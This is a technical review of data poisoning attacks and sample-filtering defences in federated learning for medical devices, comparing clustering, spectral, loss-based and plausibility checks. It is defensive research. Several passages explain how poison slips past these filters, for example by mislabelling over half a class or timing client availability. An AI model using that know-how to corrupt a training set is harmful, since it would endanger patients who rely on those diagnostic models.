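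An attacker can exploit this timing. Tolpegin and colleagues found that when at least 10% of clients were malicious, making them available more often could reduce recall by over 20 points. If phones train only while charging, an attacker can easily do this by leaving the compromised ones plugged in. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes "On-Off" label flipping, in which an attacker behaves well to build a good reputation with the server, flips labels for a while, then behaves well again. The recovery from early poisoning suggests that filters can still save the model by removing false labels partway through training. This may not extend to backdoors, which honest data contradicts much less directly.

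### The case that production systems are robust

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that most attack papers assume far too many compromised clients. The papers commonly assume up to 25%, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's phone keyboard, with its roughly one billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who can only poison data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and manipulates the updates directly. They studied untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs.

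In the paper's largest simulation, 34,000 clients learned to recognise handwritten characters, with 50 of them training in each round. Compromised clients flipped the labels of all their data, and the attack gave each of them up to 20,000 poisoned samples, compared with about 20 samples for an honest client. With 0.1% of clients compromised, accuracy under plain averaging fell by 2 points according to the paper's introduction and about 5 according to its results section. It fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on a dataset of shopping records.

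Shejwalkar and colleagues credit this robustness to the random choice of clients. At 0.1%, 34 of the 34,000 clients are compromised, so only about one in twenty rounds with 50 participants includes a compromised client. In the other rounds the model trains on clean data and can recover, much as it did in the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues.

They also varied the amount of poisoned data per client separately from the number of clients. More flipped samples made each poisoned update larger and more harmful. When they limited a compromised client to 100 times the average amount of data, a limit they regard as realistic, the damage became negligible under defences that screen or limit updates. Under plain averaging, the damage depended on the dataset. They conclude that capping each client's data would be an effective defence that needs few resources. A cap would suit phones better than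 hospitals, which differ in size for legitimate reasons.

To study training across institutions, they simulated 50 organisations that collect data from many users, some of whom submit poisoned data. They either spread the compromised users evenly over the organisations or concentrated them in a few. Neither arrangement had any effect, even with plain averaging. This fits the $1 - 2qs$ estimate, in which many slightly poisoned clients have the same effect as a few heavily poisoned ones. However, there was so little poisoned data that the test could hardly have shown a difference.

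Later work has taken up this criticism but has not settled what share of malicious clients is realistic. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) agrees that unrealistic assumptions misrepresent how well attacks work in practice, but it tests attacks with 1% to 10% malicious clients, at least ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning. *XFED* (2026), which manipulates updates directly, tests up to 30%, even in a simulation with 10,000 clients.

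### Whether this holds for a few hospitals

The argument is strong for a network of wearables with many thousands of owners, because an attacker would need to compromise a great many devices, unless a flaw in the firmware or companion app gave access to them all at once. Most of the argument's assumptions fail for a federation of hospitals.

*BadSampler* (2024) gives 2 to 10 clients as the practical range for training across institutions, with all of them taking part in every round. One poisoned client is then at least 10% of the federation and affects every round. In the one-parameter example, the average is 0.96 with one poisoned client among 50, and 0.5 with one among four equal hospitals.

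Shejwalkar and colleagues also assumed that poison comes from individual users, who can falsify only what they submit. But a records clerk or an intruder in a hospital's database can relabel thousands of patients. They dismissed attacks on the training software at institutions because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the systems. Contracts deter a hospital from cheating on purpose, but they don't stop an attack through a compromised supplier. About half of networked hospital devices have known vulnerabilities, which suggests that hospital systems are less well maintained than they assumed.

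Shejwalkar and colleagues also used a lenient measure of damage. They compared the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round with and without the attack. A federation could match that accuracy only if it had trustworthy test data for picking the best round. More importantly, hospitals probably worry most about a targeted attack that hides one diagnosis, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that harm. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even in systems with state-of-the-art defences, although similar flipping has no effect as an untargeted attack. Their study gives good reason to doubt dramatic claims about phones and wearables, but it doesn't show that a federation of five hospitals can do without a filter.

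### Medical images and accidental errors

All of these measurements come from photographs, clothing, handwriting and shopping records. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) used medical data, a public collection of over 33,000 skin images. They altered training images with Nightshade, a tool designed to disrupt image generators with changes too subtle for people to notice. A standard image classifier trained on the altered images had lower precision and recall than one trained on clean images, and it missed lesions that the clean model detected.

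Gerhart and Iyangar's results support the idea that poison can harm a diagnostic model without visibly changing the images, but they show little about how much poison that takes. They present the damage in charts and don't state what share of the images they altered. They trained one model on pooled data, so no averaging diluted the poison. The clearest percentages in the paper concern defences against inputs altered after training, which is a different problem. The experiments used photographs, so they don't show whether an ECG or wearable model in a federation would be more or less fragile.

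Accidental labelling errors should do less harm than deliberate ones at the same rate, provided that the accidental errors are spread across different wrong labels. Suppose 60% of the recordings of atrial fibrillation are mislabelled. If the errors are spread evenly over nine other diagnoses, each wrong diagnosis gets under 7% of the recordings, and the correct one, with 40%, is still the most common. If an attacker labels all the affected recordings "normal", the false label outnumbers the true one by three to two.

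Elgharieb, Alexan and colleagues (2025) tested both patterns on clothing images in *SpyShield*, flipping labels at random in one set of simulations and in a fixed cycle in another. They used 3 malicious clients out of 30, 10 out of 50 and 40 out of 100. The random flips resemble careless labelling, but they all came from malicious clients, whereas real carelessness would probably put a few errors in every client's data. The comparison therefore tests the effect of changing which wrong labels are used, but not the effect of spreading the errors across all clients.

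In practice, accidental errors are often systematic too. A loose electrode, for example, tends to produce the same false alarm each time. If ten hospitals share a faulty program for proposing diagnoses, all ten send −1, so the average includes no correct values to dilute the error.

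## Signals that separate poisoned samples from clean ones

Averaging client updates only partly dilutes the effect of poisoned data, so a client has good reason to look for poisoned samples in its own data before training. A filter scores each sample and removes or repairs those with suspicious scores. This works only if poisoned samples score differently from clean ones.

### The assumption behind every filter

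Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that poisoned samples cannot be assumed to differ from clean ones. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then became more likely to predict "cat" for other pictures that contained a hat. The hats worked as a trigger, yet a filter has no obvious reason to remove pictures of cats in hats. Some triggers occur without an attacker. In ImageNet, a large photo collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model predict "tennis ball". Similarly, a pacemaker leaves sharp spikes in an ECG, and if nearly all such recordings in a training set carry one diagnosis, the spikes could act as a trigger for it.

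Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), common sanitisation filters assume that poison lies far from clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples with it. They argue that any natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger. In a heart clinic, however, the strongest feature might be pacemaker spikes, and removing those recordings would harm patients who have pacemakers.

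Researchers were looking for such differences before federated learning existed. Cretu and colleagues sanitised training data for anomaly detectors in 2008, and Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues studied poisoning in health care in 2014. Work in 2017 bounded the damage an attacker could do despite a filter, and two papers from 2018 looked for differences in the model's internal calculations instead of the raw data.

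### Distance from the centre of a class

The simplest signal takes a sample's features $x$ and label $y$ and measures how far the sample lies from the centroid $\mu_y$, the average of all samples with that label:

$$s(x, y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$$

A distance filter removes the samples farthest from the centroid of their class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, combined this filter with one that measures distance only along the line between the centroids of two classes. They calculated an approximate upper limit on the test error that any attack could cause. The limit holds if the dataset is large enough and the filters don't remove much useful clean data.

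The filter's results depended on where its centroids came from. With the true centroids, the error in telling handwritten 1s from 7s could not exceed 7%, even after an attacker added 30% poisoned data. When the filter had to calculate the centroids from the poisoned data, an attack with the same amount of poison raised the error to 40%. Even the true centroids gave less protection on film reviews, where 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% because the many irrelevant features made poisoned samples harder to detect.

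Distance filters suit accidental faults, which tend to occur independently of one another, but these filters are likely to miss a small trigger. A trigger that shifts 50 of a recording's 5,000 points by 0.2 millivolts moves the recording a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{50} \times 0.2 \approx 1.4$ millivolts. Two healthy people whose tracings differ by 0.1 millivolts at every point are $\sqrt{5000} \times 0.1 \approx 7.1$ millivolts apart.

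### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

A false label may stand out because similar samples have a different one. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) compares each sample with its $k$ nearest neighbours. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold $\eta$, the sample gets that label. For example, if eight of the ten recordings most similar to a "normal" one show atrial fibrillation and $\eta$ is 0.7, the filter changes the label to atrial fibrillation and keeps the recording.

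Paudice and colleagues tested relabelling on breast cancer data, handwritten digits and spam, with 100 training samples for each. Flipping the most damaging 20% of labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its level without an attack, except for a very slight increase on the digits. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

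They set $\eta$ to 0.5, so with two classes the majority of neighbours always decides the label. They chose $k$ using 100 trusted samples and described the need for a small trusted set as reasonable, but in their experiments that set was as large as the training set.

Comparing a sample's label with its neighbours' labels misses false labels that outnumber the true ones nearby, and poisoned samples that are correctly labelled. Relabelling samples to match their neighbours can also erase rare diagnoses. Paudice and colleagues expected wrong relabelling to affect both classes about equally, but that is unlikely when one class is much smaller than the other.

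### Training loss and held-out accuracy

Training loss measures how badly a model fits a sample's recorded label. A common version is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to that label. For a sample labelled "normal", the loss is about 0.05 if the model gives "normal" a probability of 0.95, and about 3.9 if it gives only 0.02. A loss-based filter trains a model on all the data, computes each sample's loss and discards the samples with the highest losses.

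A high loss can expose a label that contradicts many similar recordings. However, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that poisoned samples need not have high loss under the model trained on them. After a successful backdoor attack, for example, the model has learned the attacker's labels and fits them well. A correctly labelled but unusual heart rhythm may also have a high loss because the model has seen few examples of it.

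Another test asks whether a sample helps or harms the model on separate, trusted data. If $S$ is the training set, the effect of sample $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \text{accuracy}(S) - \text{accuracy}(S \text{ without } i)$$

A negative value means the model does better without the sample, so the filter discards it. Paudice and colleagues note that this approach scales poorly. A hospital with 22,400 recordings would have to train 22,400 extra models, though approximations can estimate a sample's influence without retraining. Removing one sample also rarely changes the measured accuracy, since a test on 500 trusted recordings cannot register a change smaller than 0.2 percentage points.

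*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains that the test also fails against backdoors. The trusted data doesn't contain the trigger, so poisoned samples appear harmless.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues study how the model reaches its answer by examining its activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes from each input. The network may label both a normal ECG and a poisoned recording of atrial fibrillation "normal", but it responds to a healthy rhythm in the first and to the trigger in the second, so their activations should differ.

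The method trains a network on the suspect data and collects the activations of its last hidden layer. It groups them by class, compresses each sample's activations to ten numbers, and divides each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every sample to the nearer of two centroids and then recalculates the centroids. K-means produces two clusters even in a clean class, so the method also needs a way to tell whether either cluster is poisoned.

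The quickest way to identify a poisoned cluster is to compare cluster sizes. Clean classes usually split about evenly, though in the worst cases the split was 70 to 30. A slower but more reliable test is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify that cluster's samples. If the model assigns more of them to one particular other class than to their recorded label, the cluster is probably poisoned. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this test separated every poisoned cluster from every clean one.

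On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering identified poisoned samples with almost 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% on the raw images. It also worked when the researchers merged three digits into one class, which is encouraging for a diagnosis that covers several kinds of patient. But they reported no test with less than about 9% of a class poisoned. Clustering may miss poisoned samples if there are too few to form a cluster, or if they make up about half the class, so that neither cluster looks suspicious.

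### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use a network's internal numbers but give each sample a continuous score:

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the representation of sample $i$, the list of activations it produces in a chosen layer, and $\bar r$ is the average representation of all samples with the same label. The vector $v$ has length 1 and points in the direction in which the deviations $r_i - \bar r$ vary most. The dot product measures how far a sample deviates in that direction, and squaring it removes the sign. The method relies on poisoned samples differing enough from clean ones to determine this direction.

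Suppose six recordings have the label "normal" and the network represents each with two numbers. Recording F actually shows atrial fibrillation and contains a trigger. The average of the six representations is $\bar r = (3, 3)$, and the direction of greatest variation is $v \approx (0.71, 0.71)$.

| Recording | Representation | Deviation from average | Deviation along $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
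| A | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
| B | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
| C | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| D | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| E | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 2.0 |
| F | (8, 8) | (5, 5) | 7.07 | 50.0 |

A filter that removes the recording with the highest score removes F, but F would have the same score if it were a genuine normal recording from an unusual patient. Without F, another recording would have the highest score, so the ranking alone cannot show that anyone has poisoned the data.

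The signal also weakens as the poisoned share of the class grows. If that share is $c$ and the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance $D$ apart, the overall average lies $cD$ from the clean average and $(1-c)D$ from the poisoned one. When one recording in six is poisoned, the poisoned average is five times as far from the overall average as the clean one is. When three in six are poisoned, both are equally far from it, and the score no longer separates the two groups.

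Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining usually brought the attack success rate to within a percentage point of a clean model's. Removal worked less well when the model had only partly learned the backdoor. In one such case, where the attack had succeeded 74% of the time, filtering left 57 of the 250 poisoned images in place, but retraining still reduced the success rate to 2%.

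The published algorithm discards many clean samples. It removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned samples from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a maximum of 250 and ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, so its precision cannot exceed 6.7%. Clean accuracy still stayed at 92% to 93%. In a medical dataset, however, removing 375 recordings from every diagnosis would eliminate any diagnosis that has fewer than 375.

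### Combining the two on chest X-rays

Tamang's preprint *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (September 2026) tested whether the two signals work better together. The medical dataset was PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 training X-rays, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels and labelled as pneumonia or normal. Tamang also used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, for comparison. As the trigger, Tamang added a white square of 3 by 3 pixels near a corner of each poisoned image, then labelled the image as the target class, which was "normal" for the X-rays. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set and ran each configuration five times.

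The fused score is

$$g_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat s_i + \tfrac{1}{2} f_i$$

where $\hat s_i$ is the sample's spectral rank within its class, from 0 to 1. The flag $f_i$ is 1 if the sample falls in the smaller of two activation clusters and that cluster holds at most 35% of the class. Otherwise it is 0.

The table gives average results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The share of the target class is calculated from the number of images in that class.

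| Dataset | Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Clustering recall | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
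| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

Fusion did better than spectral signatures alone in every row except the last. Tamang does not claim that fusion beats clustering alone, since recall and AUROC are different measures. On the X-rays, fusion had almost no room to improve on clustering, because at 10% poisoning clustering found between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run with no false alarms.

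Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an image only if it is in the small cluster and among the top 10% of its class by spectral rank. In the one run reported in detail, at 5% poisoning, recall fell from 100% to 61.7%, with no gain in precision. The cutoff explains the loss, because it let the rule flag at most 145 of the class's 1,449 images, and 235 were poisoned. The rule found 145 of those 235.

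Both signals failed on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, when half of the target class was poisoned. Tamang suggests that clustering flagged nothing because neither cluster was below the 35% limit, but does not explain the spectral failure. Under the spectral formula, the likely reason is that clean and poisoned groups of equal size lie equally far from their common average. Spectral results also declined steadily on each dataset as the poisoned share of the class rose, which supports this explanation. Combining the signals could not help, since both fail when half of the class is poisoned.

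Clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays. On clean CIFAR-10 images it raised none in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 in the other two. Tamang has no firm explanation. Each class has 5,000 images, so these numbers equal 34.6% and 30.0% of one class. They would fit a single clean class splitting unevenly enough for its smaller cluster to fall below the 35% limit, and Chen and colleagues had already seen clean classes split 70 to 30. A hospital could lose about a third of its recordings of one diagnosis this way, even without an attack.

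### Checks particular to medical devices

Genuine medical readings must also fall within the limits of the body and the sensor. A plausibility check compares readings and their timestamps with fixed rules and reports which rule a reading broke. For example, oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100%, and a living patient's temperature cannot be 60°C. Other rules can flag a signal that changes too fast, stays perfectly flat, or exactly repeats an earlier stretch. Sensor noise makes an exact repeat very unlikely in a genuine recording. These checks do not need a trained model or a clean dataset, and a nurse can understand their output. The limits should reflect what is physically possible rather than what is usual, because dangerous but genuine readings are often the most important ones to include in a model's training data.

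Such rules miss any false value that is plausible, such as a dangerously low glucose reading raised to a normal one. Comparing two sensors can help. An ECG counts the heart's electrical beats and a finger clip counts pulses of blood, so their totals over a minute should nearly match. If the ECG gives 118 and the clip gives 74, the difference suggests that at least one is wrong, though not which. Glucose readings can be compared in a similar way. Mitra and colleagues describe an insulin-dosing app, d-Nav, that accepts readings typed in by the patient or sent from a linked meter or continuous monitor. When a patient uses both a meter and a continuous monitor, a filter can compare their readings, allowing for the continuous monitor's lag of a few minutes.

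The ECG and the finger clip can also disagree for a real medical reason. In atrial fibrillation, some heartbeats push out too little blood to produce a pulse at the finger, so the clip counts fewer beats than the ECG. A strict filter would then remove good examples of the condition the model should detect. The comparison also gives little protection when both signals pass through one device, such as a bedside monitor, because an intruder who controls it could change both to match. Neither kind of check examines the diagnosis, so neither detects label flipping.

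### When no one holds the whole dataset

Steinhardt, Paudice, Chen, Tran, Tamang and their colleagues tested their filters on pooled data. In a federation, each client has to apply the filters to its own part of the data.

A client may have too few samples for these signals to work. If a hospital has four recordings of a rare rhythm, at most three of each recording's ten nearest neighbours can share its label, so a majority vote would relabel all four if the other neighbours share a different label. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures requires a number of samples per class proportional to $d \log n / c$, where $d$ is the length of the representation, $n$ the number of samples and $c$ the poisoned share. With 64 numbers per representation and 5% poison, that is about 12,000 recordings of one diagnosis if the unstated constant is 1. The method has worked with about 5,000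 images per class, but a wearable with a few dozen recordings has far fewer than that.

A client usually has no clean reference set either, so it computes centroids from data that may already be poisoned. In experiments by Steinhardt and colleagues, error reached 40% under this condition. The server could send out a trusted set, but recordings from one hospital may be a poor standard for another. A client could also use the shared model as a reference, computing losses and representations with it. However, the model may already be poisoned, or may not yet have learned the trigger well enough to make poisoned samples stand out.

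Differences in class mix can hide poison from a filter that would find it in pooled data. If poisoned samples make up a share $p$ of a client's data and genuine samples of the target class make up $q$, the poisoned share of that class is

$$c = \frac{p}{p + q}$$

Suppose two hospitals of equal size each have 2% poisoned data aimed at the same diagnosis. If genuine cases make up 20% of the records at the first hospital, 9% of the class there is poisoned. If they make up only 2% at the second, half of the class is poisoned, and both clustering and spectral signatures are likely to fail. Pooling the records would bring the poisoned share of the class to about 15%, well within the range in which both signals worked on the X-rays. Clients that cannot share records can still use federated clustering, which gives each client some view of the others' data through shared summaries such as centroids.

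## A federated clustering filter built for medical devices

In November 2022, Chen and colleagues at South China University of Technology (not the Chen group that developed activation clustering) proposed a federated clustering filter for IoMT networks. Each client clusters its own samples, the server groups the clients' centroids, and each client then deletes the samples whose labels disagree with the rest of their cluster. Their paper, *Try to Avoid Attacks*, also criticised update screening as resource-intensive.

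### Similar features, different labels

The filter relies on the fact that a neural network's early layers respond to simple features such as edges and strokes, while its late layers respond to the combinations that decide the label. Chen and colleagues compared a clean handwritten 8 with a poisoned copy. The two produced very similar "shallow" features in the early layers but had little in common in their "deep" features in the late layers. Grouping samples by their shallow features should therefore place a poisoned sample among samples of its original class, where its false label stands out.

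Activation clustering is likely to fail when poison makes up about half of the target class. The success of Chen and colleagues' filter depends instead on how much of the original class the attacker altered. Suppose 2% of a hospital's records are genuine cases of the target diagnosis and another 2% are poisoned. If the attacker made the poison from recordings of atrial fibrillation, which make up 20% of the records, only a tenth of those recordings have false labels, and the other nine-tenths can outvote them.

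Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only a small part of one class and that the defender knows the number of classes. Poisoned data with correct labels passes the filter because its labels match its cluster. The filter also needs a fixed set of labels, so it does not suit a model that predicts the next glucose reading.

The clients need a common network to compute the features, which Chen and colleagues train with federated learning. They don't state which layer supplies the features or how long the clients train before filtering. This initial training must use unfiltered data, but that may do little harm because features such as edges depend less on the labels than deep features do.

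### From raw samples to a cleaned training set

The method has six steps:

1. Each client passes its samples through the early layers of the shared network and records their shallow features.
2. The client runs k-means on these features, with as many clusters as it has classes.
3. The client sends the server its centroids and its cluster assignments.
4. The server clusters the centroids in a single round and returns the result.
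5. The client gives each cluster its most common label and removes every sample with a different label.
6. The clients train on the remaining samples with FedAvg.

K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between the samples and the centroids of their clusters:

$$\phi = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{a \in U_j} \lVert a - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $U_j$ is cluster $j$, $\mu_j$ is its centroid, and $a$ is the list of features of one sample. Suppose four samples have one feature each, with values 1, 2, 9 and 11. The clusters {1, 2} and {9, 11} have centroids 1.5 and 10, and the squared distances from the samples to their centroids add up to 2.5. For the clusters {1} and {2, 9, 11}, the total would be about 44.7. The calculation does not use labels, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot change the clusters directly.

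The last step differs slightly from standard FedAvg because Chen and colleagues' formula gives every participating client the same weight, however many records it has. A client therefore keeps its full influence on the shared model even if the filter removes a third of its samples.

### The debt to k-FED

The clustering comes from k-FED, a method for grouping data across many devices that Dennis, Li and Smith (2021) developed in *Heterogeneity for the Win*. They used it to train separate models for different groups of devices and to choose varied clients for each training round. They did not design it to detect poisoned data.

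In k-FED, each device runs k-means and sends its centroids to the server. The server starts with one device's centroids and repeatedly adds whichever remaining centroid lies farthest from the set, until the set has $k$ members. It then assigns every centroid to the nearest member. Each device sends one message and receives one, and the server can assign a late device's centroids to clusters without contacting the other devices. This suits wearables, which often lose their connection.

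K-means can recover the true groups reliably if they lie far enough apart. Dennis and colleagues start from a condition for data held in one place:

$$\lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert \ge c\,(\tilde\Delta_r + \tilde\Delta_s), \qquad \tilde\Delta_r = \sqrt{k}\,\frac{\lVert A - C \rVert}{\sqrt{n_r}}$$

The table $A$ contains all samples, $C$ is the same table with each sample replaced by its cluster's centroid, and $n_r$ is the number of samples in cluster $r$. The fraction behaves like a standard deviation in the direction where the samples spread most. Dennis and colleagues give $c = 100$ as sufficient for their proof. With that value and ten clusters, two clusters whose fractions both equal 1 must have centroids at least $100 \times 2\sqrt{10} \approx 632$ units apart.

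Dennis and colleagues found far smaller separations in their real datasets than the condition requires, even after choosing a number of clusters that kept most of them reasonably far apart. K-FED still produced clusters about as good as those from a method that needs many rounds of communication. It can therefore still cluster well when the data fails the condition, but the guarantee no longer applies.

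Chen and colleagues tell each client to check the condition, but they don't give a value for the constant or say what a client should do if it fails the check. Their version of the formula also subtracts the clusters, rather than the centroids, from $A$, which looks like a copying error.

Chen and colleagues' experiments also fall outside the conditions that favour k-FED. Its most useful guarantee applies when each device has data from at most $\sqrt{k}$ of the $k$ clusters. With ten digits, the limit is three per client, but Chen and colleagues set ten clusters for every client. This makes the separation that Dennis and colleagues require about three times as large as at the $\sqrt{k}$ limit. *Secure Federated Clustering* (2022), which Chen and colleagues cite, argues that the limit may rarely hold in practice. In a medical network, it might hold for a patch on one patient, who may only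 ever show a normal rhythm and one arrhythmia, but it would seldom hold for a general hospital, which sees almost every diagnosis.

### Counting the votes

Suppose a cluster has 100 images of handwritten 3s and an attacker has relabelled eight of them as 2s. The vote is 92 to 8 for "3", so the client removes the eight poisoned images and keeps the rest. If the attacker had relabelled 55, "2" would win 55 to 45, and the client would remove the 45 clean images and train on the 55 poisoned ones. This would be worse than using no filter, because the filter would delete the correct labels that could have counteracted the false ones.

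An attacker who can edit a hospital's database could easily mislabel more than half of its records for a rare diagnosis. Several well-known experiments go much further. Tolpegin and colleagues, for example, had each malicious client relabel all its dog images as cats. Every image in a cluster of those dogs would have the same label, so the filter would remove nothing.

The filter can also delete clean samples. If k-means puts 500 genuine 4s and 400 genuine 9s in one cluster because they look alike, the client deletes the 400 9s. It can even delete a whole class. If there are ten clusters for ten digits and the 1s split into an upright cluster and a slanted one, only eight clusters remain for the other nine digits. At least one digit is then not the majority label in any cluster, so the client deletes every image of it. Healthy heartbeats also vary a good deal, so "normal" could easily be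 the majority label in several clusters and leave none for a rare diagnosis.

### What the server's round adds

In Chen and colleagues' formulas, the server groups whole clusters without moving individual samples between them. Each client then takes a majority vote among only its own samples. The server can therefore change a vote only by merging two or more of the same client's clusters.

Merging clusters can help. Suppose a client has a small cluster of 30 atrial fibrillation recordings, 20 of them relabelled as normal, and a larger cluster of 200 with correct labels. With a separate vote in each cluster, the filter would keep the 20 poisoned recordings in the small cluster and delete the 10 clean ones. If the server merges the two clusters, the correct label wins by 210 to 20. But if the merged clusters contain different diagnoses, the vote would delete the recordings of the less common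 one.

Adding up the votes from all the clients would make much fuller use of the federation. If ten clients each had 100 images of the digit 3, and one client had false labels on 55 of them, the combined vote would be 945 to 55 and that client would remove the right images. But clients would have to report how many samples of each label they have in each cluster, which would reveal how common each diagnosis is at each hospital. A malicious client could also report invented votes.

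Chen and colleagues did not compare their filter with a version that skips the server and votes only on local clusters, so their results can't show whether federating the clustering improves the filter.

### Tests on digits and chest X-rays

Chen and colleagues simulated ten clients on one computer, and the server picked eight of them at random in each round. They used two datasets of 28-by-28-pixel images. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, and ChestMNIST contains shrunken chest X-rays. They trained a small neural network on the digits and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on the X-rays.

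The label-flipping attack relabelled 3s as 2s in MNIST and "mass" as "nodule" in ChestMNIST. The backdoor attack altered a few pixels, and the hybrid attack combined the two. For comparison, Chen and colleagues tested three defences that screen updates. AUROR discards the smaller of two groups of updates, FoolsGold gives less weight to clients with suspiciously similar updates, and Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours.

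Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

| Dataset and attack | Clustering filter | Krum | FoolsGold | AUROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, label flipping | 92.43% / 2.32% | 90.67% / 11.42% | 90.43% / 14.39% | 88.46% / 35.30% |
| MNIST, backdoor | 86.23% / 4.33% | 81.54% / 3.47% | 82.61% / 18.54% | 80.13% / 22.48% |
| MNIST, hybrid | 87.35% / 5.24% | 84.46% / 9.67% | 84.22% / 14.76% | 82.53% / 41.36% |
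| ChestMNIST, label flipping | 87.43% / 4.32% | 84.67% / 16.42% | 85.43% / 18.39% | 82.21% / 43.29% |
| ChestMNIST, backdoor | 85.76% / 7.72% | 82.65% / 5.47% | 84.49% / 19.72% | 76.13% / 24.73% |
| ChestMNIST, hybrid | 84.29% / 6.87% | 82.16% / 11.67% | 83.09% / 18.42% | 80.25% / 46.81% |

The filter had the highest accuracy in all six tests and the lowest attack success rate in four. Krum stopped more backdoor attacks on both datasets, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge this only for MNIST. They give one figure per test with no measure of variation between runs, so the 0.86-point gap on MNIST could be due to chance.

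They also tested the filter on MNIST with larger shares of attackers among the participating clients:

| Attackers among participating clients | Label flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91.23% / 3.42% | 84.23% / 5.34% |
| 50% | 89.14% / 4.21% | 82.45% / 7.42% |
| 75% | 87.14% / 7.21% | 80.67% / 9.36% |

A majority vote can still work when three-quarters of the clients are attackers because each client votes separately. If each attacker relabels a fifth of its 3s, the correct label wins at every client, however many attackers there are. With three-quarters of the clients attacking, 15% of all 3s would have false labels. Chen and colleagues don't report how many samples each attacker poisoned, but the low attack success rates suggest that it was less than half of the class. They also don't report how the other three defences performed with these larger shares of attackers.

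### Doubts about the results

The comparison favours the filter because all the attackers poisoned data but still ran the filter. They behaved like honest clients with poisoned data, which is the setting that suits a client-side filter. The three screening defences are also designed for malicious clients, but the experiments include none.

The best accuracy Chen and colleagues reached on MNIST was 92.43%, which is low for such an easy dataset. Dennis and colleagues reached between 94.5% and 98.0% with federated models trained on MNIST digits, even though some of the digits were turned sideways or upside down. All four defences scored poorly, so wrong removals by the filter cannot fully explain the low accuracy. The training may have been too short, or the clients' data may have differed a great deal, but Chen and colleagues don't state how they divided the images among the clients. Accuracy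 was also lowest under the backdoor attack, which is strange because backdoor attacks normally leave clean accuracy almost unchanged.

Neither table includes a baseline with no attack, or one with an attack but no defence. Chen and colleagues plot an unprotected model in a chart and describe its accuracy under the backdoor attack on ChestMNIST as very close to the filtered model's. This suggests that the filter did not reduce accuracy much there, but it doesn't show how often the attack would have succeeded without the filter.

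The most serious omission is the share of clean samples that the filter removed. A low attack success rate does not prove that the filter found the poison. If the vote deleted every image labelled "nodule", correctly or not, the model would never learn to predict "nodule", and the mass-to-nodule attack would always fail. Overall accuracy would hardly change if nodules were rare. Precision and recall would show how accurately the filter identified poisoned samples, but Chen and colleagues report neither.

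This may be true of the X-rays. Radiologists distinguish a nodule from a mass mainly by size, with the boundary at 3 centimetres. If an X-ray 28 pixels wide shows a chest about 40 centimetres wide, each pixel covers about 1.4 centimetres, so 3 centimetres is only about two pixels. Shallow features would probably not separate nodules from masses at that resolution.

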